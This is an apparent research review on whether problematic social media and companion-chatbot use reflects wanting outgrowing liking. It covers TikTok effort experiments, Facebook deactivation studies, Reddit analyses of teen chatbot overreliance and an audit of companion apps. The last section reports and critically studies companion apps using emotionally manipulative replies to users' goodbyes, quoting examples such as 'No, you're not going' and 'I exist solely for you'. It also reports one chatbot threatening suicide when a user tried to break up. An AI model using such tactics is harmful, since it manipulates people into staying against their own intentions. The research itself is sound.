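In a second study, *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) asked 411 people aged 18 to 30 similar questions about wanting and liking but measured problematic use with a different scale of nine yes-or-no questions. This time, people who liked social media more did report more problems, and liking alone explained about 5% of the variation in problems. Wanting explained a further 12%, well below the earlier 43%, and once it was included, liking was no longer a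 significant predictor. Liking predicted hours spent on social media slightly better than wanting did.

The second study also corrected a flaw in the first. In 2021 the researchers showed people the logos of social media apps and asked how much each one made them want to check the app. The answers correlated 0.44 with problematic use. In 2022 they also showed logos of other apps, such as the App Store, and subtracted those ratings from the ratings for social media logos. The correlation with problematic use fell to 0.08, which was not significant, so the earlier result may have come partly from people who rate any logo highly. People who reacted more to the social media logos still checked their accounts more often.

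Wadsley and Ihssen added a reaction-time task to measure urges that people may not be aware of. Participants saw an app logo on a picture of a phone and pressed one key to "approach" it, which made the picture grow, or another to "avoid" it, which made the picture shrink. They approached social media logos in 666 milliseconds on average, compared with 784 for ordinary apps such as Maps and Weather. They were also about 20 milliseconds slower to avoid the social media logos. Familiarity alone would have made both responses faster, so the logos seem to attract people. But the attraction was no stronger in people with more problematic use. It predicted more frequent checking, but explained less than 2% of the variation. If it reflects incentive salience, then incentive salience for social media is common among young adults and does not distinguish those who have a problem.

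A broader survey measured wanting by asking about willpower. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, recruited 749 people in Hungary and asked which of four substances and ten behaviors, including social media use, they had overdone in the past year. For each one, participants imagined an ideal occasion and rated how good they would feel before, during and after, and how much willpower they would need to hold back or stop. More intense users expected to need more willpower at all three points, but expected very slightly less pleasure before and during use.

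Asking about willpower helps to distinguish wanting from liking. But the strongest result was for willpower afterwards, which participants rated by how hard it would be to abstain for the next 24 hours. Someone who does something once a week can easily skip a day, so heavy and light users would answer this question differently even if no one's wanting had been sensitized. File and colleagues also analyzed all the substances and behaviors together, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for social media alone. And because participants rated only the things they said they had overdone, the study could not compare them with untroubled users.

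### Clicking for time on TikTok

When urges are hard to report, researchers can instead measure how hard people will work. *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that did this. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans and predictions in advance.

Participants first clicked a mouse as fast as they could, so that the researchers could set the difficulty for each person. They then received a series of offers to click for points, each worth between two and five. The easiest required clicking at 30% of their top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest at 90% for 17 seconds. Anyone who refused an offer waited for the same length of time and got one point. The researchers told participants that more points would mean more time on TikTok and less time reading magazines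 in a waiting period afterwards, but everyone in the first experiment got the same amount of time. During the waiting period, participants rated how pleasant they found the app at that moment, which measures experienced utility much better than a general judgment of the app does.

To turn the choices into a measure of wanting, the researchers fitted a model with two steps:

value = (βR × reward) − (βE × effort)

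chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + value))

Here βR is how much a person cares about extra points, and βE is how much they mind extra effort. (In the version that fitted best, added effort counted more against an offer when the effort was already high.) The acceptance bias, α, is a general readiness to accept offers. When an offer's reward exactly balances its effort, giving it a value of 0, a person accepts it 50% of the time if their α is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Gunschera and colleagues used α as their measure of wanting and regard it as a direct counterpart of incentive salience.

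In Experiment 1, 95 people aged 18 to 27 came to the laboratory twice, about a week apart, and worked once for TikTok and once for Netflix. The gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok, with a Bayes factor of 145, meaning the data were 145 times as likely if the gap differed between platforms as if it did not. The difference came from liking, because people enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix while their acceptance bias was about the same for both. Incentive sensitization would have widened the gap by raising wanting.

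The conditions were not quite equal. Participants scrolled TikTok on their own phones, but with Netflix they had a minute to choose something and then had to stay with it. Netflix is also engaging, so a similar result for TikTok does not show that TikTok has little pull.

Experiment 2 tested 235 people online, 122 who had agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and 113 who had disagreed. Everyone did the task twice, once for ordinary TikTok and once for TikTok in greyscale with the sound off. This was a devaluation test, and the researchers had found in a pilot study that removing the colour and sound made the app much less pleasant. People tried each version for a minute and a half before clicking for it, so they knew what they were working for.

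| Comparison | Acceptance bias | Enjoyment during use |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok against Netflix | no clear difference | lower for TikTok |
| Grey, silent TikTok against ordinary TikTok | no difference | much lower for grey, silent TikTok |
| People who felt addicted against those who did not | no clear difference | higher in people who felt addicted |

The people who felt addicted enjoyed ordinary TikTok more than the comparison group did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They also lost more enjoyment when it turned grey and silent, after which the two groups no longer clearly differed. Their choices were no less sensitive to this devaluation than the comparison group's, although they should have been less sensitive if their use had become compulsive in the way drug use can. In both experiments, acceptance bias was unrelated to scores on a standard social media addiction questionnaire. Gunschera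 and colleagues conclude that incentive sensitization probably doesn't drive problematic TikTok use, though they stress that the distress people report is real.

### Does the effort task measure wanting?

This conclusion assumes that acceptance bias is a good measure of wanting, which the devaluation result gives reason to doubt. Making TikTok grey and silent lowered enjoyment by about one standard deviation, but the estimated change in acceptance bias was almost zero (−0.005 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about −0.13 to 0.12).

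If people click because they expect to enjoy TikTok, and TikTok becomes half as enjoyable, each point should bring half as much pleasure. A five-point offer would lose more value than a two-point offer, so βR should fall. The acceptance bias, α, should fall too. The researchers rescaled points and effort so that an average offer counts as roughly zero, which means that α reflects how readily a person accepts an average offer. That offer would now be worth less, yet α did not fall.

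Many participants were probably not clicking to get TikTok. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* (Mehrhof and Nord, 2025), participants played the original version of the task for points, with no social media on offer, and accepted 77% of the challenges. Refusing a challenge saves no time, because the person has to wait anyway, so some people may prefer clicking to waiting, or want to do well at a game. A less likely explanation is that everyone, including the people who said they were not addicted, wanted TikTok just as much after it had become dull. Sensitized wanting can survive devaluation, but it would be odd for it to do so equally in people with no sign of a problem.

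Other results also suggest that acceptance bias is a general trait. Mehrhof and Nord found that it was lower in people who reported more apathy or less ability to feel pleasure, and that it stayed fairly stable when people repeated the task a week later. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* reports that it was lower both in people with depression and in people who had recovered from it. So the parameter does capture something real about motivation, but a person's overall readiness to make an effort is different from how much they want to use one particular app.

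In Zhang and colleagues' formula, incentive salience multiplies the reward, so its closest counterpart in the effort model is βR, the weight on points. The main tests did not use βR. It would help to know whether people who feel addicted put more weight on points when the points buy TikTok than when the points buy something else.

Another difficulty is that the effort task did not include social media cues. It showed people offers of points, not TikTok's icon or notifications, whereas the surge of wanting in Wyvell's rats depended on a cue. Gunschera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reactions to cues. Mehrhof and Nord do cite studies in which drugs that raise dopamine made people more willing to work for rewards, and lowering dopamine made them less willing. These studies support using effort to study wanting in general, but they do not show that α would detect a brief urge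 set off by a phone.

The experiments are therefore only weak evidence against incentive salience on TikTok. The liking results are more reliable, because people rated their enjoyment while using the app and the ratings responded strongly to the devaluation. These results count against the popular idea that people who feel addicted to an app get little out of it. Gunschera and colleagues also take them as evidence against incentive sensitization. That goes too far, because Robinson and Berridge require only that wanting outgrow liking. Still, a person who greatly enjoys TikTok has an ordinary reason to use it a lot, and may feel addicted because using it leaves too little time for other things.

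The results may also depend on who counted as addicted. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, 30% believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6% reached the threshold on the problem-use scale. A group chosen by a single question about feeling addicted may contain many people with mild problems, and averaging could hide a difference that exists only in the most severe cases.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

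Economists usually infer how much people benefit from a product by looking at what they would pay for it, or what they would need to be paid to give it up. That means inferring experienced utility from decision utility. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this inference by having people go without Facebook.

The researchers recruited 2,743 American users and asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the November 2018 elections. The procedure made it in people's interest to answer honestly. Among the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and kept the others as a control group. More than 90% of those paid to deactivate complied.

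Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. They also knew less about the news. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. That is about 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy. About 80% agreed that deactivation had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

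Yet the median user, after weighting to match the population of American Facebook users, had asked for $100 to leave for four weeks, and the mean was $180. Allcott and colleagues tested whether people overvalued Facebook because they had never tried life without it. They asked people to price a second four-week break, once at the start of the experiment and again at the end of the first break. The comparison group answered the same questions, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The first break lowered people's price by at most 14%.

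Some of this looks like an error in predicted utility. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people expected 20 minutes on Facebook to make them feel better, but it made them feel worse. People also wanted less money to stay off Facebook after the break than before it, which is consistent with their having missed it less than they expected, although a weakened habit would have the same effect. But such mistakes are too small to explain why people who felt slightly better without Facebook still wanted so much money to stay off it.

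The remaining difference may mean that people wanted Facebook more than it was worth to them, or that they valued things that questions about happiness do not measure, such as following the news or keeping up with acquaintances. Allcott and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. They note that people pursue things other than happiness, but also that researchers can easily shift the prices people name.

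The experiment also did not measure how pleasant Facebook was during use. An hour of Facebook can be enjoyable and still leave a person slightly worse off if it replaces time with friends. When the researchers asked people by text message how they felt that day, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

### Limits people set on themselves

A second experiment tested whether people use social media more than they would choose to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a phone app to record how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent 153 minutes a day on these.

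One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and an app closed when someone reached its limit. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group set limits tight enough to matter, and 78% still had them at the end of the 12-week study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

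This is hard to explain if people use social media as much as they want to, because anyone who wanted to spend less time on Instagram tomorrow could just close it. A limit is worth paying for only if a person expects to want more time on the app tomorrow than they would choose for themselves today. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song represent this with a temptation term. If u(x) is the value a person places in advance on x hours of use, then at the moment of use they act as if the value were u(x) + γx, where γ (gamma) is the strength of the temptation.

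For example, let u(x) = 4x − x², in dollars. In advance, the person judges 2 hours to be the best amount, worth $4. If γ is 1, they act as if the value were 5x − x² and stay for 2.5 hours, which they had judged to be worth $3.75. The extra half hour, a fifth of their total use, reduces the value by 25 cents, but using the app is still worth much more to them than not using it at all.

The researchers also tested for habit by paying a separately chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using an app more today therefore increases demand for it later. When the researchers included both habit and temptation in their model, they estimated that self-control problems account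 for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

The estimate varied widely between participants. It was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%. People were also partly aware of the problem, because they predicted their future use almost correctly, underestimating it by about 6 minutes a day.

The study took place in the first months of the pandemic, which could have affected these figures. Its surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal, so merely offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. People spent about half of the time the limits saved on other phone apps.

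Temptation in this model resembles incentive salience, since both raise the pull of an activity at the moment of choice without making it more valuable. But the experiment does not show that they are the same. A person may enjoy every minute of scrolling late at night and still want a limit because they will be tired in the morning. Wanting and liking agree in that case, and the person's immediate enjoyment conflicts with their work the next day. The survey answers fit this reading fairly well. The payments improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted, while happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly.

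How quickly the temptation fades would help to distinguish the two. Some participants who reached a limit could override it at once, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes. If the urge to scroll fades as quickly as the cue-triggered effort of Wyvell's rats, a two-minute wait should remove much of it, whereas a person weighing tonight's fun against tomorrow's fatigue would have less reason to change their mind. The researchers are comparing the different waiting times in a separate paper.

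### What later studies add

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that overuse costs the average person about $4.62 every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. By comparison, individual platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, based on the usual method of asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave. The deactivation experiment suggests that this method somewhat exaggerates the benefits, but after a modest correction they would still exceed the estimated cost of overuse.

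The brief also reports a 2025 experiment by Allcott and others in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks. Well-being rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half the 2018 effect on a similar index. Leaving therefore improved well-being again, but the benefit was small for the average user. None of these experiments was designed to study feeds of short videos like TikTok's, which have spread widely since the 2020 study.

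The brief proposes that designers distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. People use an addictive feature in the moment but would choose in advance to do without it. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time. Both increase the time people spend, so a company cannot tell them apart from its usage records. It could instead offer users the chance to switch a feature off for the following day and see how many accept.

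People can also have a reason to stay on social media without feeling strong urges or much pleasure. According to the brief, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that social media appears to benefit its users when researchers consider each person separately, but that the overall effect is negative once they include the harm to non-users. Someone may stay on Instagram because their friends are there and they would miss out if only they left, even though they would prefer that nobody used it. This could explain part of the $100 that people asked for to leave Facebook. It applies much less to a companion chatbot that a person talks to in private, since giving it up does not cut them off from their friends.

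## Chatbot users who say they cannot stop

Some users of companion chatbots describe deleting the app and reinstalling it days later. Most of these accounts come from pseudonymous posts on Reddit. The posts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but weaker evidence of a gap between wanting and liking, because the writers say more about the time the chats take and the problems they have caused than about how enjoyable they still are.

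### Teenagers on Character.AI

People on Character.AI chat with fictional characters, imitations of celebrities or characters they have invented. The company allowed users as young as 13 until November 2025, when it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied teenagers' posts on the app's Reddit forum, which has over 2.5 million members.

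They searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", then added others that kept turning up, including "quit", "craving" and "unhealthy". This produced 6,133 posts. After discarding duplicates and deleted posts, they used a language model to pick out posts whose writers were clearly aged 13 to 17. They then checked these by hand and kept 318 posts from 291 accounts.

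One researcher then coded the posts using a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which divides behavioral addiction into six components.

| Component | Meaning | Most frequent code | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | use clashes with the rest of life or with the person's own wishes | frustrated about their own use | 18.9% |
| Salience | the activity dominates thoughts and behavior | feeling attached to bots | 13.5% |
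| Withdrawal | distress when the person cannot use it | upset by updates to the app | 6.9% |
| Relapse | returning after an attempt to quit | describing a relapse | 4.7% |
| Tolerance | needing more to get the same effect | use that "started out innocent" | 4.1% |
| Mood modification | using it to change how one feels | improves mood | 4.1% |

Conflict also included putting the app before everything else (12.6%), shame (5.7%) and giving up hobbies (5%). One teenager had skipped classes to chat. Another had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction because they were giving all their ideas to the bot.

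It is not surprising that conflict was the most common component, because the search favored people at odds with their own use. Someone who happily chats every evening has little reason to write "quit" or "unhealthy". Many of the posters wanted help, and 11% of the posts asked for advice on quitting. The coding also affected the ranking. In 12.3% of posts, users described the app as a way of coping with stress or distress, but the researchers counted these among the reasons for starting. If they had counted them as mood modification, that component would have been one of the more common ones.

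Conflict is also weak evidence of whether users enjoy the app. Some of the guilt came from fear of being judged, and one teenager asked whether spending so much time on the app was really bad if it brought them joy.

### Role-play, companionship and endless questions

Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 posts and comments about several chatbots, including ChatGPT, from 14 forums. They kept only entries in which people described their own use as addictive, and sorted most of them into three types.

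The largest, with 125 entries, was escapist role-play, in which people become absorbed in stories they create with the chatbot. The draw was usually the chance to interact with an admired character or celebrity (30 entries) or to escape from daily life (22). Another 22 entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so much that it interferes with a person's life. One of these users had daydreamed about a public figure long before finding a chatbot version of him, and said the app made the problem far more intense. Among role-players who reported any symptoms, 66% said that chatting dominated their thoughts or behavior.

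In the 86 entries about pseudosocial companionship, people treated the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative. Intimacy was the main attraction (33 entries), though a few people valued the chatbot as a free therapist or as someone they could not hurt. Loneliness came up in 23 entries. Among people with symptoms, 36% of these users reported trouble managing their emotions, compared with 17% of role-players. One user recalled that the chats felt good, but also recalled sometimes crying over how much time they had spent on something imaginary.

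Only 13 entries described people compulsively asking for information, which Shen and colleagues call the "epistemic rabbit hole". These people often told themselves that it was productive, and they liked how quickly the answers came. Nine of them reported symptoms. Six described conflict with the rest of their lives, and three described changes in their thinking, such as brain fog. None reported a relapse, but there are too few cases to conclude much from that.

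Most people who tried to recover began by cutting down their use or deleting the app. This had mixed results for every type, with users describing it as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Hobbies and similar outlets, such as writing stories, drawing or gaming, worked better for role-players, who described them as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Spending more time with other people helped all four companionship users who mentioned trying it, but none of the three role-players.

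These numbers are very small, and people may be more willing to report success than failure. Still, many users seem to want something the chatbot provides, such as a story or company, and to accept it from another source. That fits deliberate desire or relief from distress better than an urge aimed at the chatbot itself.

Shen and colleagues also used Griffiths's components, but they found salience most often, in 55% of the 197 entries that reported symptoms, followed by conflict, in 32%. People opened more conversations at once or used chatbots for more purposes, but the researchers did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing ever more time. The two studies ranked the components differently, which is a reason not to give either ranking much weight.

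### Does the companion's role matter?

For *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums about AI companions, without searching for words about addiction. They used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between users and their companions. They also used it to assign each companion a role, most often friend (36%) or romantic partner (31%), and to check for signs of Griffiths's components of addiction.

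Mood modification was the most common sign overall and appeared in 38% of exchanges with romantic partners. Signs that the companion dominated the user's thoughts and behavior were most common with soulmates (32%) and romantic partners (29%). Disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), even though users credited coaches with helping them grow. This may be because people who ask a chatbot for help with their goals also write more about failing to meet them.

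The researchers used a low threshold for signs of addiction. In their example, a user sends a companion a photo of a burrito and is left blushing and distracted at work. They counted this as both mood modification and salience, but a text from a new boyfriend could have the same effect. The language model also matched human judgments of these signs only 80% of the time. The study is therefore more useful for comparing roles than for estimating how many users have a problem.

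### Urges, regret and relief

None of these studies measured the urge before a chat and the pleasure during it. The published excerpts give some idea of both, although Namvarpour and colleagues and Shen and colleagues reworded them to protect the writers' privacy.

Few excerpts describe an urge without enjoyment. The clearest comes from a teenager who was anxious whenever they were offline and missing their bot, but felt bad while chatting because the characters were fake. Agarwal and colleagues quote an almost identical sentence from a different forum, so both quotes may come from the same person. Another teenager, aged 14, said the app kept them there for hours and made them feel awful. Only reports like these appear to match the wanting-liking account, and even they are ambiguous, because a person can enjoy an affectionate message and be saddened a moment later by the thought that nobody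 wrote it.

Enjoyment followed by regret is easier to find. Shen and colleagues describe a user who reinstalled a chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, enjoyed 25 minutes of role-play, then felt guilty and deleted it again. This resembles the temptation that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured in social media users.

Other people mainly describe relief from loneliness or low mood. One teenager had deleted Character.AI many times but always reinstalled it when feeling low. In 18 of the 318 posts by teenagers, use fell once the writer had new friends, a relationship or other priorities, and some said the urge had faded too. An urge caused by a lasting change in the dopamine system should not fade so easily after changes like these.

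Updates to Character.AI also served as an accidental devaluation test. In 17 posts, teenagers said they had stopped because new content filters made the chats too restricted or boring. One had spent over ten hours a day on the app and described having been addicted. For these users, wanting fell along with liking. Others were upset by the updates and looked for similar apps, which suggests they still wanted what they had lost.

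Some people who enjoy their chats could still be sensitized, but a single post written during a bad week cannot show how their wanting and liking have changed since they started.

### Why the posts cannot give a rate

Suppose that among 100,000 users of a companion chatbot, 1,000 feel strong urges to use it without enjoying it, and 20,000 enjoy their chats but regret the time they spend on them. If 1 in 10 of the first group and 1 in 200 of the second write a forum post about their experience, each group produces 100 posts. A reader of the forum would think the two experiences were equally common, though the second is 20 times as common as the first.

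Nobody knows the real posting rates. People probably post more when they are distressed, and those who drift away out of boredom may never write about it. Searching for "addict" and "quit" further skews the sample toward distressed users. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who had recognized a problem and chose to share it. Collecting more posts the same way would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

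To estimate a rate, researchers have to measure wanting and liking in people they did not recruit for having a problem. *When the market asks no price* reports that in one such experiment, by Kirk and colleagues, 23.4% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

### Is addiction the right word?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues argue that researchers have applied the addiction label too freely. Their 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* that they concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not demonstrate a distinct behavioral addiction.

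They also doubt that the studies show attachment in the psychological sense, which would mean wanting to stay close to the chatbot, turning to it in distress, using it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated from it. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder, but it becomes problematic use when the person loses control over it, lets it displace other priorities or continues despite real harm.

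Dolan cites a 2017 paper in the journal *Addiction* that called for strict criteria so that scientists would not mistake ordinary habits for disorders. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) questioned the idea of ChatGPT addiction because they saw too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Vasiliu (2026) notes in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists a disorder of chatbot use. Vasiliu reserves "addiction" for severe and persistent cases with loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

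Shen and colleagues reply that failing to recognize real problems also hurts people. They present their Reddit entries as the evidence of harm that critics said was missing. They also note that experts agree some gamers are seriously harmed, even though the formal diagnosis of gaming disorder is still disputed. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favor an addiction framework, and argue that a chatbot's apparent attentiveness and empathy can turn a tool into a relationship.

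The Reddit entries show that some users are being harmed, but not that addiction is the best explanation, because researchers who code posts for the components of addiction tend to find them. A student who thought about an exam all day, slept badly, neglected friends and felt uneasy on days off would show several of these components. Namvarpour and colleagues code the posts they study with an addiction model, though they avoid the word "addict" and write of "overreliance".

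Vasiliu describes a man who needed help but did not neatly fit the label. The man, who was 50 and had a history of depression, used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and left out romantic themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days while still using the chatbot, so the romance seems to have been more of a problem than the chatting.

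Whether compulsive chatbot use is called "addiction" has limited bearing on the question of wanting and liking, because definitions of addiction concern control and consequences. A man who loses his job over chats he loves could meet such a definition. A woman who feels a mild daily urge to open a chatbot that bores her probably would not, although only she wants to use a chatbot without enjoying it.

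### Questionnaires that leave out pleasure

Questionnaires could in principle measure that gap in many people at once. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, almost all of which relied on surveys. Many of the studies adapted their questions from scales for social media, smartphones or computers, and one took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

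The items quoted in the review cover control ("I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"), attachment ("ChatGPT is like an intimate friend") and discomfort without the chatbot. None covers whether the conversations are pleasant. Some also do not clearly indicate a problem, since a person who always prefers ChatGPT for finding information may simply find it useful. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of these scales assume problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming problems, which researchers need to test.

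According to Vasiliu, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, developed with 1,040 adults in Taiwan, covers preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning. Someone who loves the conversations could get the same score as someone who is bored by them.

The resulting rates vary widely. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey of students in Zimbabwe that put addictive use at 33%. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence". Because these surveys used different questions and thresholds, they cannot show that dependence is more common in one group than another. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* also cautions that a high score on its dependence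 scale does not necessarily mean addiction or harm. Self-reports of addiction can mislead too. For example, people who felt addicted to TikTok did not clearly work harder for it.

The limited evidence on enjoyment suggests that it often rises with dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes a survey of 123 Replika users. Those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. Two of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed linked problematic use to flow, a state of deep absorption that people usually enjoy. Both findings describe users on average, so they don't rule out a minority whose enjoyment has faded.

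Ihssen and Wadsley asked social media users only eight questions about wanting and liking. Researchers could adapt these questions for chatbots to find that minority, without creating a new addiction scale.

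## Companion apps that delay goodbyes and call users back

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot has usually decided to stop, so the next few minutes show whether the app can keep them chatting longer than they intended. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues recorded how companion apps reply to goodbyes, then tested the replies on people, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Many of the replies kept people chatting, but not because people expected to enjoy it more.

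Nobody has to say goodbye to software. Yet in a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users did so before leaving, more often after long conversations. (A month-long trial discussed later treats a voluntary goodbye as a measure of attachment.)

### How the apps answered

The researchers tested Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness. They held 200 short conversations on each app, starting afresh each time so that it couldn't draw on earlier chats. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a prepared list, and saved the reply. The 1,200 farewells came from the researchers, not ordinary users, though the paper calls them "real".

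Two people then judged whether each reply was manipulative. A reply counted if it suggested the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed for an answer, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

PolyBuzz gave such replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The paper's headline figure, 37.4%, is the average for these five apps. Flourish gave none, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

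The count of manipulative replies is broad. About a third of them suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. The audit also cannot show where the replies came from. A company may have written instructions to produce them, they may be a side effect of training, or, on some apps, they could come from the personality written by whoever created the character. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. When one woman tried to break up with hers, it threatened suicide. Another user had modeled that chatbot on a mentally ill character from a book.

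### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

In the first experiment on staying longer, 1,161 people recruited online chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that the required time was over and asked them to pick one of three goodbyes to send. Once Jessie answered, they could leave or keep chatting. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. A prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared, and the researchers measured what people did before they left, for up to ten minutes.

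| Jessie's reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something missed | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
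| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Hurt at being left | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic made people stay longer, send more messages and write more words. Hinting that the user would miss something worked best, adding 82 seconds and 3.4 messages. The paper describes this as an increase of up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. Such hints appeared in only about 6% of replies from the five apps that used manipulation.

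People said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to continue. But those who got a neutral reply left after 16 seconds on average, so most people were probably ready to leave.

### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

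Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people in the chat. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which makes sense if annoyed people sent a complaint and left. When Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, curiosity had the opposite effect, perhaps because such a needy reply put people off. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the increases.

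A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chatting. The hint again increased use, and the length of the earlier chat made no difference. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57.

People therefore stayed longer for reasons other than pleasure. But the researchers asked whether continuing *would be* fun, pleasant or enjoyable, which measures predicted utility. They did not ask how pleasant the extra minutes turned out to be, so the study doesn't show whether people liked or disliked them. A company would still be wrong to treat those minutes as a sign of satisfaction, because the hint increased use without making the chat seem more appealing.

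The curiosity questions, such as "I wanted to learn what the chatbot would say next," come closer to measuring wanting. In the second experiment, therefore, a kind of wanting rose while expected pleasure did not.

### Why this is not yet incentive salience

Curiosity about what a chatbot is hinting at should fade once the person finds out what it is, whereas incentive salience can return whenever its cue does. Users had chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes at most, which is far too little exposure to show incentive sensitization, and the hint worked just as well after five minutes.

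People can also stay for a few more messages out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once after the app responded manipulatively to their goodbye. About 43% of these people answered politely, 31% seemed curious and 15% reacted negatively, and some fit more than one description. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person, told to stay by force, offered to come back after eight that evening.

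Everyone who answered the hint counted as curious, typically for a reply like "Sure what is it?" But a polite person might say the same to someone with one more thing to say. The messages were also short, about five words each, compared with roughly ten after the other replies.

Measured curiosity explains only a small part of the hint's effect. It accounted for 6 or 7 extra seconds and about a quarter of a message in the second experiment, while the hint had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in the first. The ratings are imprecise, and people who were more curious also tended to expect more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.74), so the two are hard to separate. Politeness might account for some of the remaining effect, but the researchers did not include it in this mediation analysis.

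Guilt may matter more in longer relationships, as the researchers suggest. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another kept assuring her companion that she loved it, because it asked over and over. She thought the chatbot might need her company more than she needed its, and someone who believes this could keep chatting out of duty.

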